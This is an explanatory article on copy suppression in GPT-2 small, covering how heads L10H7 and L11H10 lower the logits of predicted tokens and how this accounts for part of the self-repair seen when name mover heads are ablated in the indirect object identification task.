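# Copy suppression heads and self-repair in GPT-2 small

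## The 2022 puzzle of heads that lower the right answer

Self-repair is a change in the later parts of a neural network that offsets some of the damage when researchers switch off an earlier part. The first known example in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, on the narrow task of finishing a sentence with the right one of two names. In 2022 researchers switched off the components that supplied the right name, and the model still supplied it. They also found two components that consistently lower the right name's score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later proposed that one mechanism, copy suppression, explains both this lowering and, by their measure, 39% of the repair.

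### How the model arrives at a next word

McDougall and colleagues use the example "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "John". GPT-2 small splits this text into tokens (each name is a single token) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP reads the residual stream and adds its output to it.

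An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its QK circuit is the set of weights that determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and its OV circuit is the set that determines what it writes into the residual stream when it attends to them. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called its logit, and the model then converts the logits to probabilities. Each token has its own unembedding direction in the residual stream, and the further the final vector extends along the direction for "John", the higher John's logit. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream halfway through the model to see which tokens it already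 predicts, a technique called the logit lens.

Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and it is possible to work out what a single head puts into it. If $h$ is the head's output at the last position, $u_t$ the unembedding direction of token $t$, and $\sigma$ the scale factor from the final rescaling, then the head contributes roughly

$$d_h(t) = \frac{h \cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

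to the logit of $t$. This is the head's direct effect. It leaves out anything the head does by changing the behaviour of later components.

Ablation is the usual way to capture those knock-on effects as well. Researchers replace the head's output with something uninformative, run the rest of the model, and see how the answer changes. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros, which can itself disrupt later components if they rely on the output's usual average. Mean ablation uses that average instead, and resample ablation uses the same head's output on some other text.

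### The end of the naming circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the example, John is the indirect object (IO) and Mary, who appears twice, is the subject (S). The researchers generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which makes IO about 35 times as probable as S. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

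They then worked backwards from the logits and isolated a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. Its early heads detect that one name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the later heads that write the answer attend less to Mary.

To find these last heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits but not the other heads, which roughly isolated each head's direct effect. Only a few heads had a large effect. Replacing the output of L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit difference. These three are the name mover heads. They place an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO and copy what they attend to. To test the copying, the researchers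 passed individual names through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five logits. It did more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head.

Swapping L10H7 or L11H10 had the opposite effect, raising the logit difference. These two heads have attention patterns similar to those of name movers, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the sign of the OV circuit flipped, they pass the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads. More generally, a negative head mainly lowers the logits of particular tokens.

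The biggest surprise came when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, because other heads made up most of the loss. The researchers called eight of these backup name mover heads.

| Class | Heads | In the intact model | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
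| Name movers | L9H9, L9H6, L10H0 | Raise IO | Absent |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower IO | Oppose the answer less; L10H7 even helps slightly |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Add little | Supply much of the logit difference |

The eight backup heads vary in behaviour. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and L11H2 favours the subject, which is odd for a head in this group. The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of L9H7, with one saying it copies the second "Mary" and the other that it writes against it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the cut-off for membership, an effect above 2%, was arbitrary. L9H0 and L9H7 also sit in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third, so removing those heads cannot change their outputs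 and can at most change how later layers process them. "Backup head" is therefore a fair name for some of the group, such as L10H10, but not all eight respond to the damage.

The task was still in use in 2026, when Haklay, Prakash and colleagues made it one of six tests of whether AI agents can work out what a circuit's components do, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the IOI circuit from memory, head by head, without running an experiment.

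### Which name L10H7 lowers

In the example, L10H7 lowers "John", the indirect object and the right answer, not "Mary", the repeated subject. Ablating the head's direct contribution improves the model's score, which is the logit difference between John and Mary. If the head pushed Mary down, it would widen that difference, and ablating it would hurt the score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in the later version of *Copy Suppression* that heads like L10H7 detect that the model is predicting the indirect object, attend back to its first occurrence and suppress it, though not by enough to change the answer. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) describe the negative name movers in the same way in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*.

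The S-inhibition heads are probably one source of the confusion, since they work against the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes them as "responsible for suppressing the wrong one". That is a reasonable summary of their effect, but the effect is indirect. They change where the name movers attend, and the name movers then copy John instead of Mary. The example sentence in Wang and colleagues' paper adds to the confusion because it has the names the other way round, with John repeated and Mary as the answer.

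### Why training would keep such a head

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In every IOI sentence, that token is the indirect object. A head that lowers the indirect object's probability increases the loss on these sentences, so why does the trained model have two such heads?

Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads let the model "hedge". The loss is logarithmic, so it is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives 99% to one token and 1% to the only alternative. Moving to 95% and 5% adds about 0.04 to the loss when the first token is right and reduces it by about 1.6 when that token is wrong. This lowers the average loss if the first token is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time.

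This is a sensible idea, but it can't be the whole explanation of IOI, where the favourite is always right by construction. If the heads help the model, they do so on other text, and a study limited to IOI sentences can't show where. Chhabra and colleagues later trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences alone, for up to 100 passes through the data. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after a hundred. The negative name movers also got stronger, which deepens the puzzle because lowering the final name brings no benefit in this training.

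There was already a hint that such heads are not limited to names or to GPT-2 small. Some months before the IOI paper, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, a very common type of head that continues repeated patterns, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues tested for this with repeated sequences of random tokens, giving each head one score for attending to the right place (prefix matching) and another for raising the logit of the token there (copying). In their models with more than 16 layers, a small number of heads scored well on prefix matching but had a negative copying score, meaning that they attended to B and lowered its logit. Olsson and colleagues called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads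 and listed them among the curiosities they could not explain. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

The resemblance to L10H7 may reflect a shared mechanism, since in both cases a head attends to a token that is likely to repeat in that context and makes the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues had early results of their own, also on repeated random tokens, in which some heads in GPT-2 small made the correct continuation less likely. But similar behaviour on two artificial tasks does not yet establish that the mechanism is the same.

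### Why removing the name movers does so little

The backup result is a puzzle about the model and also a problem for researchers. Ablation is supposed to measure how much a component matters, yet by that measure the three heads that write the answer hardly matter.

Holding the final rescaling fixed, the change in logit difference after ablating a component $c$ splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = -d_c + \sum_{k \text{ after } c} (d_k' - d_k)$$

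Here $d_c$ is the direct effect that the ablation removes, and $d_k$ and $d_k'$ are the direct effects of a later component before and after the ablation. If later components don't react, the sum is zero and the ablation effect equals the direct effect. If later components partly depend on $c$ to do useful work, the sum is negative and the loss is larger than the direct effect. In self-repair, the sum is positive. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads contribute 1.9 more after its removal than before. Ablation then shows a loss of only 0.1. A researcher who ranked heads by this loss would put the head near the bottom of the list, even though it is one of the most active in the model.

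The sum can be positive for two reasons: later heads may start copying the name, as L10H10 does, or heads that were lowering the name's logit may lower it less. Both happened in GPT-2 small after the name movers were removed, and an ablation score doesn't separate the two effects.

Negative heads cause a second kind of error. Removing one improves the score, so a method that looks only for components that help with the task will miss it. McDougall and colleagues raised both problems as obstacles to automating this sort of research, which often uses a program to ablate components one after another. Wang and colleagues' checks show that a simple score can mislead. They compared their full circuit with a cruder one that left out the negative and backup heads. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 away from the whole model's, while the cruder circuit's was only 0.1 away, so the cruder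 circuit looked better on that test. Its gaps showed up only when they knocked out further heads in both the circuit and the model, and the model kept working where the circuit did not.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too much on any one of them. They left open why the compensation happens and how it works.

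McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested the guess on a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays, resample-ablated one layer at a time, and recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after. Ablating most layers did less damage than the loss of their direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also break things downstream. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20 to the answer. The title refers to the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

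They also found that many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, but lower it less when the attention layer promoting that answer is removed. This looks much like what L10H7 and L11H10 do in GPT-2 small. Near the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

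So self-repair does not need dropout, though dropout might still add to it in a model trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness anyway, but they said they had not tested this. They also measured only whole layers, each of which contains many heads. One question they left for finer-grained work was what the compensating and the suppressing components respond to in the residual stream.

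## What head L10H7 does, as worked out in 2023

McDougall and colleagues found that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. They called this copy suppression. It isn't specific to names, so researchers can use ordinary text to find where it helps.

### From "love" to "war"

The paper's standard example is "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war". In the copying step, before L10H7 runs, components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love". This is a reasonable first guess because a word that has appeared once in a passage is more likely than usual to appear again. In the attention step, the residual stream at "and" now has a component in the unembedding direction for "love", and L10H7 attends back to "love". In the suppression step, the head writes a vector pointing the opposite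 way, which lowers the logit of "love".

The head can make "war" more likely just by lowering the logit for "love", because any probability that "love" loses goes to the other candidates. If "love" and "war" were the only two candidates and "love" were ahead by 0.5 logits, the model would give "war" a probability of 38%. Lowering "love" by one logit would raise that to 62% and cut the loss from 0.97 to 0.47. In GPT-2 small, ablating L10H7 brings "love" back as the model's answer.

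The same steps hurt performance in the naming task because the copied token, "John", is correct. In real text, there are many cases where the copied token is wrong. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords".

To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a completion as copy suppression if a token from the context met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, according to the logit lens; it was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most; and it was one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most. In the sample, 80% of completions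 qualified. This is good evidence about the completions where the head helps most, but the test left out the remaining 95%, which account for the other half of its benefit.

L10H7 could also help by changing what later components do. McDougall and colleagues tested this by ablating different paths out of the head. Cutting only its direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, while cutting only the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. The larger increase is about a third of one per cent of the model's loss on this text, which is a little over 3, but that is a fairly large effect for one head out of 144. Up to half of the indirect effect ran through L11H10, the other negative name mover. This makes sense if both heads suppress copying, because L11H10 has less left to suppress once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit. The rest of their analysis concentrates on the direct path because it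 matters most.

### Evidence from the weights

The head's weights are the same for every text, so researchers can use them to check its behaviour across the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, at least with idealised inputs. A sample of text only shows what the head does with the words it contains.

This check needs a vector to represent a token in the context. McDougall and colleagues fed the token's embedding, the vector the model starts from, through the first layer's MLP and used the output, which they called the effective embedding. It depends only on the token itself, not its context. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small had found that later components often rely on this output more than on the original embedding to identify a token. The model may re-encode tokens so early because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When the researchers subtracted the original embeddings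 from the residual stream straight after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers seem to make little use of the original embeddings.

For the OV circuit, they computed

$$M_{OV} = W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ holds the embeddings, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Each column stands for a token that L10H7 might attend to, and lists how much attending to it would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal entry is the effect on the attended token itself. For 84.70% of tokens, that entry is among the ten most negative in its column. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02%.

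Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". Seeing "the" once does little to predict whether it will come next, so there is not much copying to suppress. The result also holds fairly well on real text. In 78.24% of cases where L10H7 gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

For the QK circuit, the corresponding matrix is

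$$M_{QK} = W_U \, W_{QK} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

In this matrix, each row stands for a token the model is predicting, represented by its unembedding vector, and each column stands for a token in the context. Each entry measures how strongly predicting the row's token draws the head's attention to the column's token. The largest entry is on the diagonal in 95.72% of rows. For example, if the model predicts "love", L10H7 would attend to "love" more than to any other token in the vocabulary.

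Simple matching between similar vectors would not produce this result. It was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, so the head might respond to similar vectors whether or not they represent a prediction. Some heads do roughly that, such as L3H0, a duplicate token head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with a token's embedding in place of its unembedding vector, as if the token were present at that position and not predicted there. In L10H7, the matching token's median rank dropped from 1 to between 64 and 79, depending on the version of the embedding. In L3H0, the median rank was 2 for present tokens and about 1,900 for predicted ones. A rank of 64 out of 50,000 is still high, so L10H7 does have some tendency to attend to copies of the current token, but its tendency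 to attend to predicted tokens is much stronger.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues designed copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) to measure how much of the head's effect on real text is copy suppression. They remove everything the head does except copy suppression, then measure how much the model's predictions change.

A head's output at one position is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. If $a_s$ is the attention on token $s$ and $v_s$ the vector that the OV circuit produces from it, the output is $\sum_s a_s v_s$. CSPA changes this sum in two ways:

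1. It uses the logit lens to rank the tokens in the context by how strongly the model predicts each of them as the next token. It keeps the contributions of the top 5% and replaces the rest with averages.
2. It reduces each remaining contribution to the part that lies along its own token's unembedding direction, and keeps that part only if it is negative. With $\hat{u}_s$ as the unembedding direction scaled to length one, this means

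$$v_s \rightarrow \min(0,\; v_s \cdot \hat{u}_s)\,\hat{u}_s$$

In the proverb, the contribution from "love" passes the filter because the model strongly predicts "love" after "and". CSPA then keeps only the part that lowers the logit of "love".

To score the result, the researchers compared the model's predictions before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Their formula was

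$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{MA}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CSPA}}$ is the average divergence that CSPA causes and $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{MA}}$ the average divergence from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. If mean ablation caused a divergence of 0.10 and CSPA only 0.02, the score would be 80%.

L10H7 scored 76.9%. The first change alone gave 95.2% and the second alone gave 81.1%, so most of what CSPA loses comes from simplifying what the head writes. CSPA did better where the head mattered more, scoring 88.1% in the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most.

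### How much does 76.9% establish?

The figure depends on the measure used. KL divergence gives most weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. If the head changes the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, the loss changes but the KL divergence hardly does. CSPA keeps only contributions from strongly predicted tokens, so it deletes many such effects, but these deletions barely change a score based on KL divergence.

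McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the loss in place of KL divergence. The score was 82% for the net change in loss but only 45% for the absolute change. The scores differ so much because L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, and these effects cancel in the net figure. For example, ablating the head might raise the loss by 0.3 on one token and lower it by 0.2 on another, while CSPA raises it by 0.11 on the first and lowers it by 0.10 on the second. The net change then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a score of 90%, while the sum of the absolute changes falls from 0.5 to 0.21, a score of 58%.

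Most heads in the last three layers raise the loss on more than a quarter of completions, so L10H7 is not unusual in often doing harm. The 82% score is good evidence that copy suppression provides most of the head's benefit to the model. But the 45% score means that someone who knew only about copy suppression would often be wrong about how the head affects a particular prediction.

Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%. L10H7 scored highest, as expected, but its 76.9% looks less impressive compared with their scores than compared with zero. The test is lenient if heads with other jobs can do this well. Even with the 5% filter, for example, 50 tokens get through in a passage of 1,000.

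The biggest gap in the account is in the attention step. CSPA keeps only certain tokens but leaves the head's real attention on them unchanged, so it can show that L10H7 attends to predicted tokens but not what in the residual stream causes this. The weights suggest that the cause is the predicted token's unembedding direction. To test this, the researchers recomputed the attention on each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction, and left the OV circuit unchanged. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect.

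The failures often involved names and similar words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the restricted version did. McDougall and colleagues then let the attention on a token also depend on the unembedding directions of related word forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. On text not used for the fitting, the score rose to 61%. That is a big improvement, but the hypothesis is more complicated. It now includes some tokens attracting suppression more easily than others, and the fit does not show why they do.

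The researchers wrote that the missing 39% clearly shows that the head has other important functions, yet they interpreted the worst failures as copy suppression that the restricted version did not capture. Of 6,000 cases, 57 had a large error, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. They also found that the rest of the residual stream tends to matter for the same tokens as the unembedding direction does, which would not be expected if the head were doing a separate job. They did not know what this extra signal represents, and it also appears in the naming task.

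It is fairly clear what L10H7 writes and which tokens it attends to, but only partly clear why it attends to them. Later work with a different method supports the first two points. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to break each attention layer's activity into simpler components, called features. In layer 10 they found features that respond to earlier occurrences of a token and lower its logit, with L10H7 as the main contributor. They estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks. A head with a single main role would therefore be unusual, which is a reason to take the unexplained part of L10H7's behavior seriously.

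### What the head is good for

Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging looks better on ordinary text than it did on the naming task. Most heads concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens. L10H7 spreads it out, more than any other head. McDougall and colleagues also measured overconfidence, the tendency to give predictions more probability than their accuracy justifies. Most heads increase it, and L10H7 reduces it the most. (*Copy Suppression* also states that removing the head makes an overconfident model underconfident. That is the opposite of what its own measurement implies, so one of the two is probably a slip.)

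Better calibration may be a side effect of correcting naive copying rather than the reason the head formed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with public training snapshots, and found that harmful copying appeared before a suppressing head developed. However, that head suppresses the repeated name rather than the indirect object.

Copy suppression can also look like a preference for the truth. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer in 96% of cases. L10H7 and L11H10 attended to the false answer, here "Google", and lowered its logit. Together they accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total effect against it. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised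 the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) then put the true answer in the prompt instead. Strengthening the same two heads made the model less accurate. Multiplying their attention by five brought accuracy below 90%, and multiplying it by ten brought it below 70%. This is expected from copy suppression, because the heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether it is true or false.

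L10H7 also suppresses words related to the token it attends to. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural, a different capitalisation or another word from the same root. For example, when a recipe has already used "Wrap", the head can attend to it and suppress "wrapping". Related forms have similar unembedding vectors, but McDougall and colleagues thought the similarity too weak to fully explain the effect. The suppression of related forms also suggests that 76.9% is an underestimate in one respect, because CSPA keeps only the part of the output along the exact token's direction and discards much of the effect on related forms.

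Copy suppression may also explain the anti-induction heads that Olsson and colleagues could not account for. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head predicts a token that appeared earlier, so a copy suppression head should attend to that earlier token and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on how much they lowered the correct token's logit in repeated sequences and in the naming task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 ranked first on each. The pattern also held in a Pythia model with more than 6 billion parameters.

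The correlation leaves out heads that do only one of the two things, and the researchers found some of these when they replaced the naming task with ordinary text. It also compares effects on logits, which different mechanisms could produce. The weights of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, give more direct support. McDougall and colleagues ran their QK test on all of that model's heads, and the two that stood out were among the three that most suppressed the correct name in the naming task.

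## How copy suppression produces self-repair in the naming task

Copy suppression explains why L10H7 and L11H10 lower the correct name's logit less once the name movers are removed. The 2022 puzzle also included the backup heads that start copying the name, which work by a different mechanism.

### Less copying means less to suppress

In the intact model, the negative heads suppress "John" because the name movers have made it the leading prediction. Ablating the name movers makes that prediction much weaker, so the negative heads attend to "John" less and reduce its logit by less. The logit difference still falls, but by less than the name movers contributed.

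In a toy model, suppose the name movers add $n$ to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract a fixed fraction $k$ of that. The net contribution is $(1-k)n$. Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by only this amount, because the suppression disappears too. With $n = 3$ and $k = 0.4$, the name movers contribute 3, but ablating them lowers the logit difference by only 1.8. The negative heads' contribution goes from −1.2 to 0, which counts as 1.2 of self-repair.

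Self-repair here doesn't require a mechanism built for repair, because the negative heads follow the same rule before and after the ablation and don't have to detect any damage. Similarly, someone who loses a job also stops paying tax on the wages, so their take-home income falls by less than their salary did, but governments don't tax wages for that purpose. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) later generalized this idea, describing self-repair as the release of opposition already present in the undamaged model.

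The toy calculation does not fully explain one of the 2022 observations. If L10H7 only stopped suppressing John, its contribution would rise to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it became slightly positive. This requires the head to lower Mary more than John. Copy suppression could produce this effect if something in the damaged model predicts "Mary" strongly enough to attract the head's attention, but this is a guess.

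### Where the 39% comes from

To measure how much each component contributes to the repair, McDougall and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later component on the logit difference, before and after ablating the name movers. If $x_c$ is component $c$'s direct effect before and $y_c$ its direct effect after, its share of the self-repair is

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)}$$

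where $C$ is the set of all components after the name movers. The denominator is the total change in later components, the same sum that separates an ablation effect from a direct effect.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Later components | Before | After | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | −1.9 | −0.7 | +1.2 | 40% |
| Backup heads | +0.4 | +1.9 | +1.5 | 50% |
| Others | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 10% |
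| Total | −1.4 | +1.6 | +3.0 | 100% |

The negative heads in this example still lower the right name's logit after the ablation, but by 1.2 less than before, and this reduction counts as self-repair. In the real measurement, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the self-repair.

The 40% is the negative heads' share of the repair, not the share of the damage they undo. If the ablated name movers had been contributing 3.2 in the example, the later components would restore nearly all of it, and the negative heads alone would make up 1.2, or about 38%. If the name movers had been contributing 6.0, the negative heads would make up only a fifth of the loss, but their share of the repair would still be 40%. That share also depends on components whose contributions fall. Including one that falls by 0.6 would lower the total repair from 3.0 to 2.4 and raise the negative heads' share to 50%,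 although they behave exactly as before.

The 39% figure covers two heads, one task, one model and one ablation, so it does not estimate how much self-repair in language models comes from copy suppression. In a preliminary look at one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that wrote less against the right name after they ablated the name movers. Unlike L10H7, however, that head attended equally to the indirect object and the second mention of the subject in the intact model. Similar repair in another model may therefore have a different cause.

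It is also unclear which heads the researchers removed. *Copy Suppression* refers to three name movers in its text, but the caption of the figure showing the result mentions only those in layer 9, which would be L9H6 and L9H9. The 2024 version of the figure plots the third name mover, L10H0, among the later heads, with a direct effect both before and after the removal. So the researchers probably removed only two heads. L10H7 would respond the same way in either case, because it is in the same layer as L10H0 and can't read its output. But L11H10 can read that output, and L10H0's own response would be part of the denominator if it wasn't removed. Removing all three heads could therefore give a different percentage.

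### From two heads to one mechanism

The formula counts any change in the two heads, whatever the cause. To attribute the change to copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues had to show that the name movers' output makes these heads attend to John.

Researchers replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They then compared each head's attention to "John" with its attention to S1, the first mention of "Mary". The average gap fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, on a scale where a head's total attention is 1. A head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to has little effect on the difference between the two logits when it attends to both names almost equally.

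The researchers concluded that the name movers entirely control the negative heads' behaviour in this task, and that the 39% is therefore almost all copy suppression. "Entirely" is slightly too strong for L10H7, which kept a small preference for John, but the test is good evidence for the causal chain. Because the test replaced the name movers' whole output, it can't show which part the negative heads respond to.

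### Backup heads avoid a copied name

Backup heads also respond to the name movers. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less, while negative heads attend to it more. Backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, and negative heads lower it. After the ablation, L10H7 attends less to John and so suppresses it less, while a backup head such as L10H10 attends more to John and so copies it more. Both changes raise the logit difference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later found that the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads roughly tripled when they removed the name movers.

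McDougall and colleagues looked for this contrast in the weights. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the residual stream at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier token. When an earlier head's output changes a later head's query, researchers call this Q-composition. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they computed

$$M = \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)^\top \, W_{OV}^\top \, W_{QK} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

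with $W_{OV}$ from the name mover and $W_{QK}$ from the later head. The calculation starts with a name, finds what the name mover would write after attending to it, and uses the result as the later head's query. It then scores that query against the key of every name.

They did this for the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, and ranked how strongly the later head would attend to the copied name compared with the other 140. A median rank of 1 means that the head attends most to the copied name, and 141 means that it attends least to it. If the head's attention didn't depend on which name the name mover copied, the median rank would be about 71.

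| Later head | Role in the naming task | Median rank with L9H6 and L9H9 |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | 1 with both |
| L11H10 | Negative | 1 with both |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141 with both |
| L10H2 | Backup | 138 and 139 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 136 and 138 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 114 and 134 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 86 and 128 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 39 and 106 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 112 and 140 |

The negative heads very clearly attend more to a copied name. Three of the backup heads nearly always attend less to it, but the others are less consistent, and L11H9 even tends to attend more to the copied name with one of the two name movers. The table omits L9H0 and L9H7, which are in the same layer as L9H6 and L9H9.

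The ranks for L11H2 suggest why this backup head favours the subject in the intact model. If the name movers' output reduces L11H2's attention to John, we would expect the head to prefer Mary, and removing the name movers would allow it to attend to John. L10H0 also avoids names that the layer 9 heads have copied. It may therefore act partly as a backup when researchers remove only the two layer 9 heads, which is another reason it matters whether L10H0 was also ablated.

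The ranks in this analysis show the direction of an influence but not its strength, so a head could put a name last by a tiny margin. The keys are also computed only from the first MLP's output for each name, so they contain no information from the rest of the sentence. The analysis helps explain why heads change as they do, but measuring how much the changes matter requires the ablation results.

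### More than the predicted token

In the simplest version of the copy suppression account, L10H7 attends to John because the name movers write along John's unembedding direction and L10H7 responds to that direction. The researchers can test this directly in the naming task because they know which heads are making the prediction.

L10H7's preference for John over the first "Mary" depends on the difference between two attention scores:

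$$\Delta s = q^\top W_{QK} \, (k^{IO} - k^{S1})$$

Here $q$ is the residual stream vector at the end of the sentence, and the two $k$ vectors are those at "John" and the first "Mary". Since $q$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, $\Delta s$ splits into a contribution from each. The largest contributions came from L9H9 and L9H6 on the query side, combined with the first MLP on the key side, which fits the account so far.

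McDougall and colleagues then split each name mover's output into the part along John's unembedding direction and the part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to L10H7's preference. This fits the earlier result on ordinary text, where attention computed from the unembedding direction alone preserved only a quarter of the head's effect. Still, GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding direction contributes almost as much as the other 767 together.

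A second experiment tested whether the unembedding direction can attract attention by itself. The researchers added varying amounts of L9H9's output to the vector from which each later negative head computes its query. They repeated this with only the part of the output along John's unembedding direction, and again with only the perpendicular part. In all three cases, adding more made the negative heads attend more to John. The result was the same whether they made the change before or after the rescaling at the head's input.

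The backup heads behaved differently. They should attend less to John as the signal grows, but the part of the signal along the unembedding direction did not produce this trend. In another experiment, the researchers removed the unembedding direction from the name movers' output before it reached the queries of later heads, and most backup heads' contributions to the logit difference hardly changed. These heads therefore respond mostly to some other sign that a name has already been copied, rather than to the prediction of that name that the logit lens detects.

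So the negative heads attend to John partly because of his name's unembedding direction, but most of their preference comes from something else. These findings are compatible because the name movers write both signals. Attention depends exponentially on the scores. If the name movers raise L10H7's score for John over Mary by 0.9 through the unembedding direction and by 1.1 through the perpendicular part (invented numbers again), the head attends to John about 7.4 times as much as to Mary. With only the unembedding part, the ratio would be about 2.5, a weaker but still clear preference for John. Ablating the name movers removes both parts, and the ratio falls to 1.

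The 39% therefore doesn't depend on which part matters more, because it measures the whole change in the two heads, and the name movers cause nearly all of that change. The projection results weaken the more specific claim that the negative heads attend to John only in response to the model's prediction of him. The 39% applies if copy suppression means attending to a predicted token and lowering its logit, but the figure should be lower if the term covers only responses to the unembedding direction alone. McDougall and colleagues don't give a separate estimate for that narrower definition.

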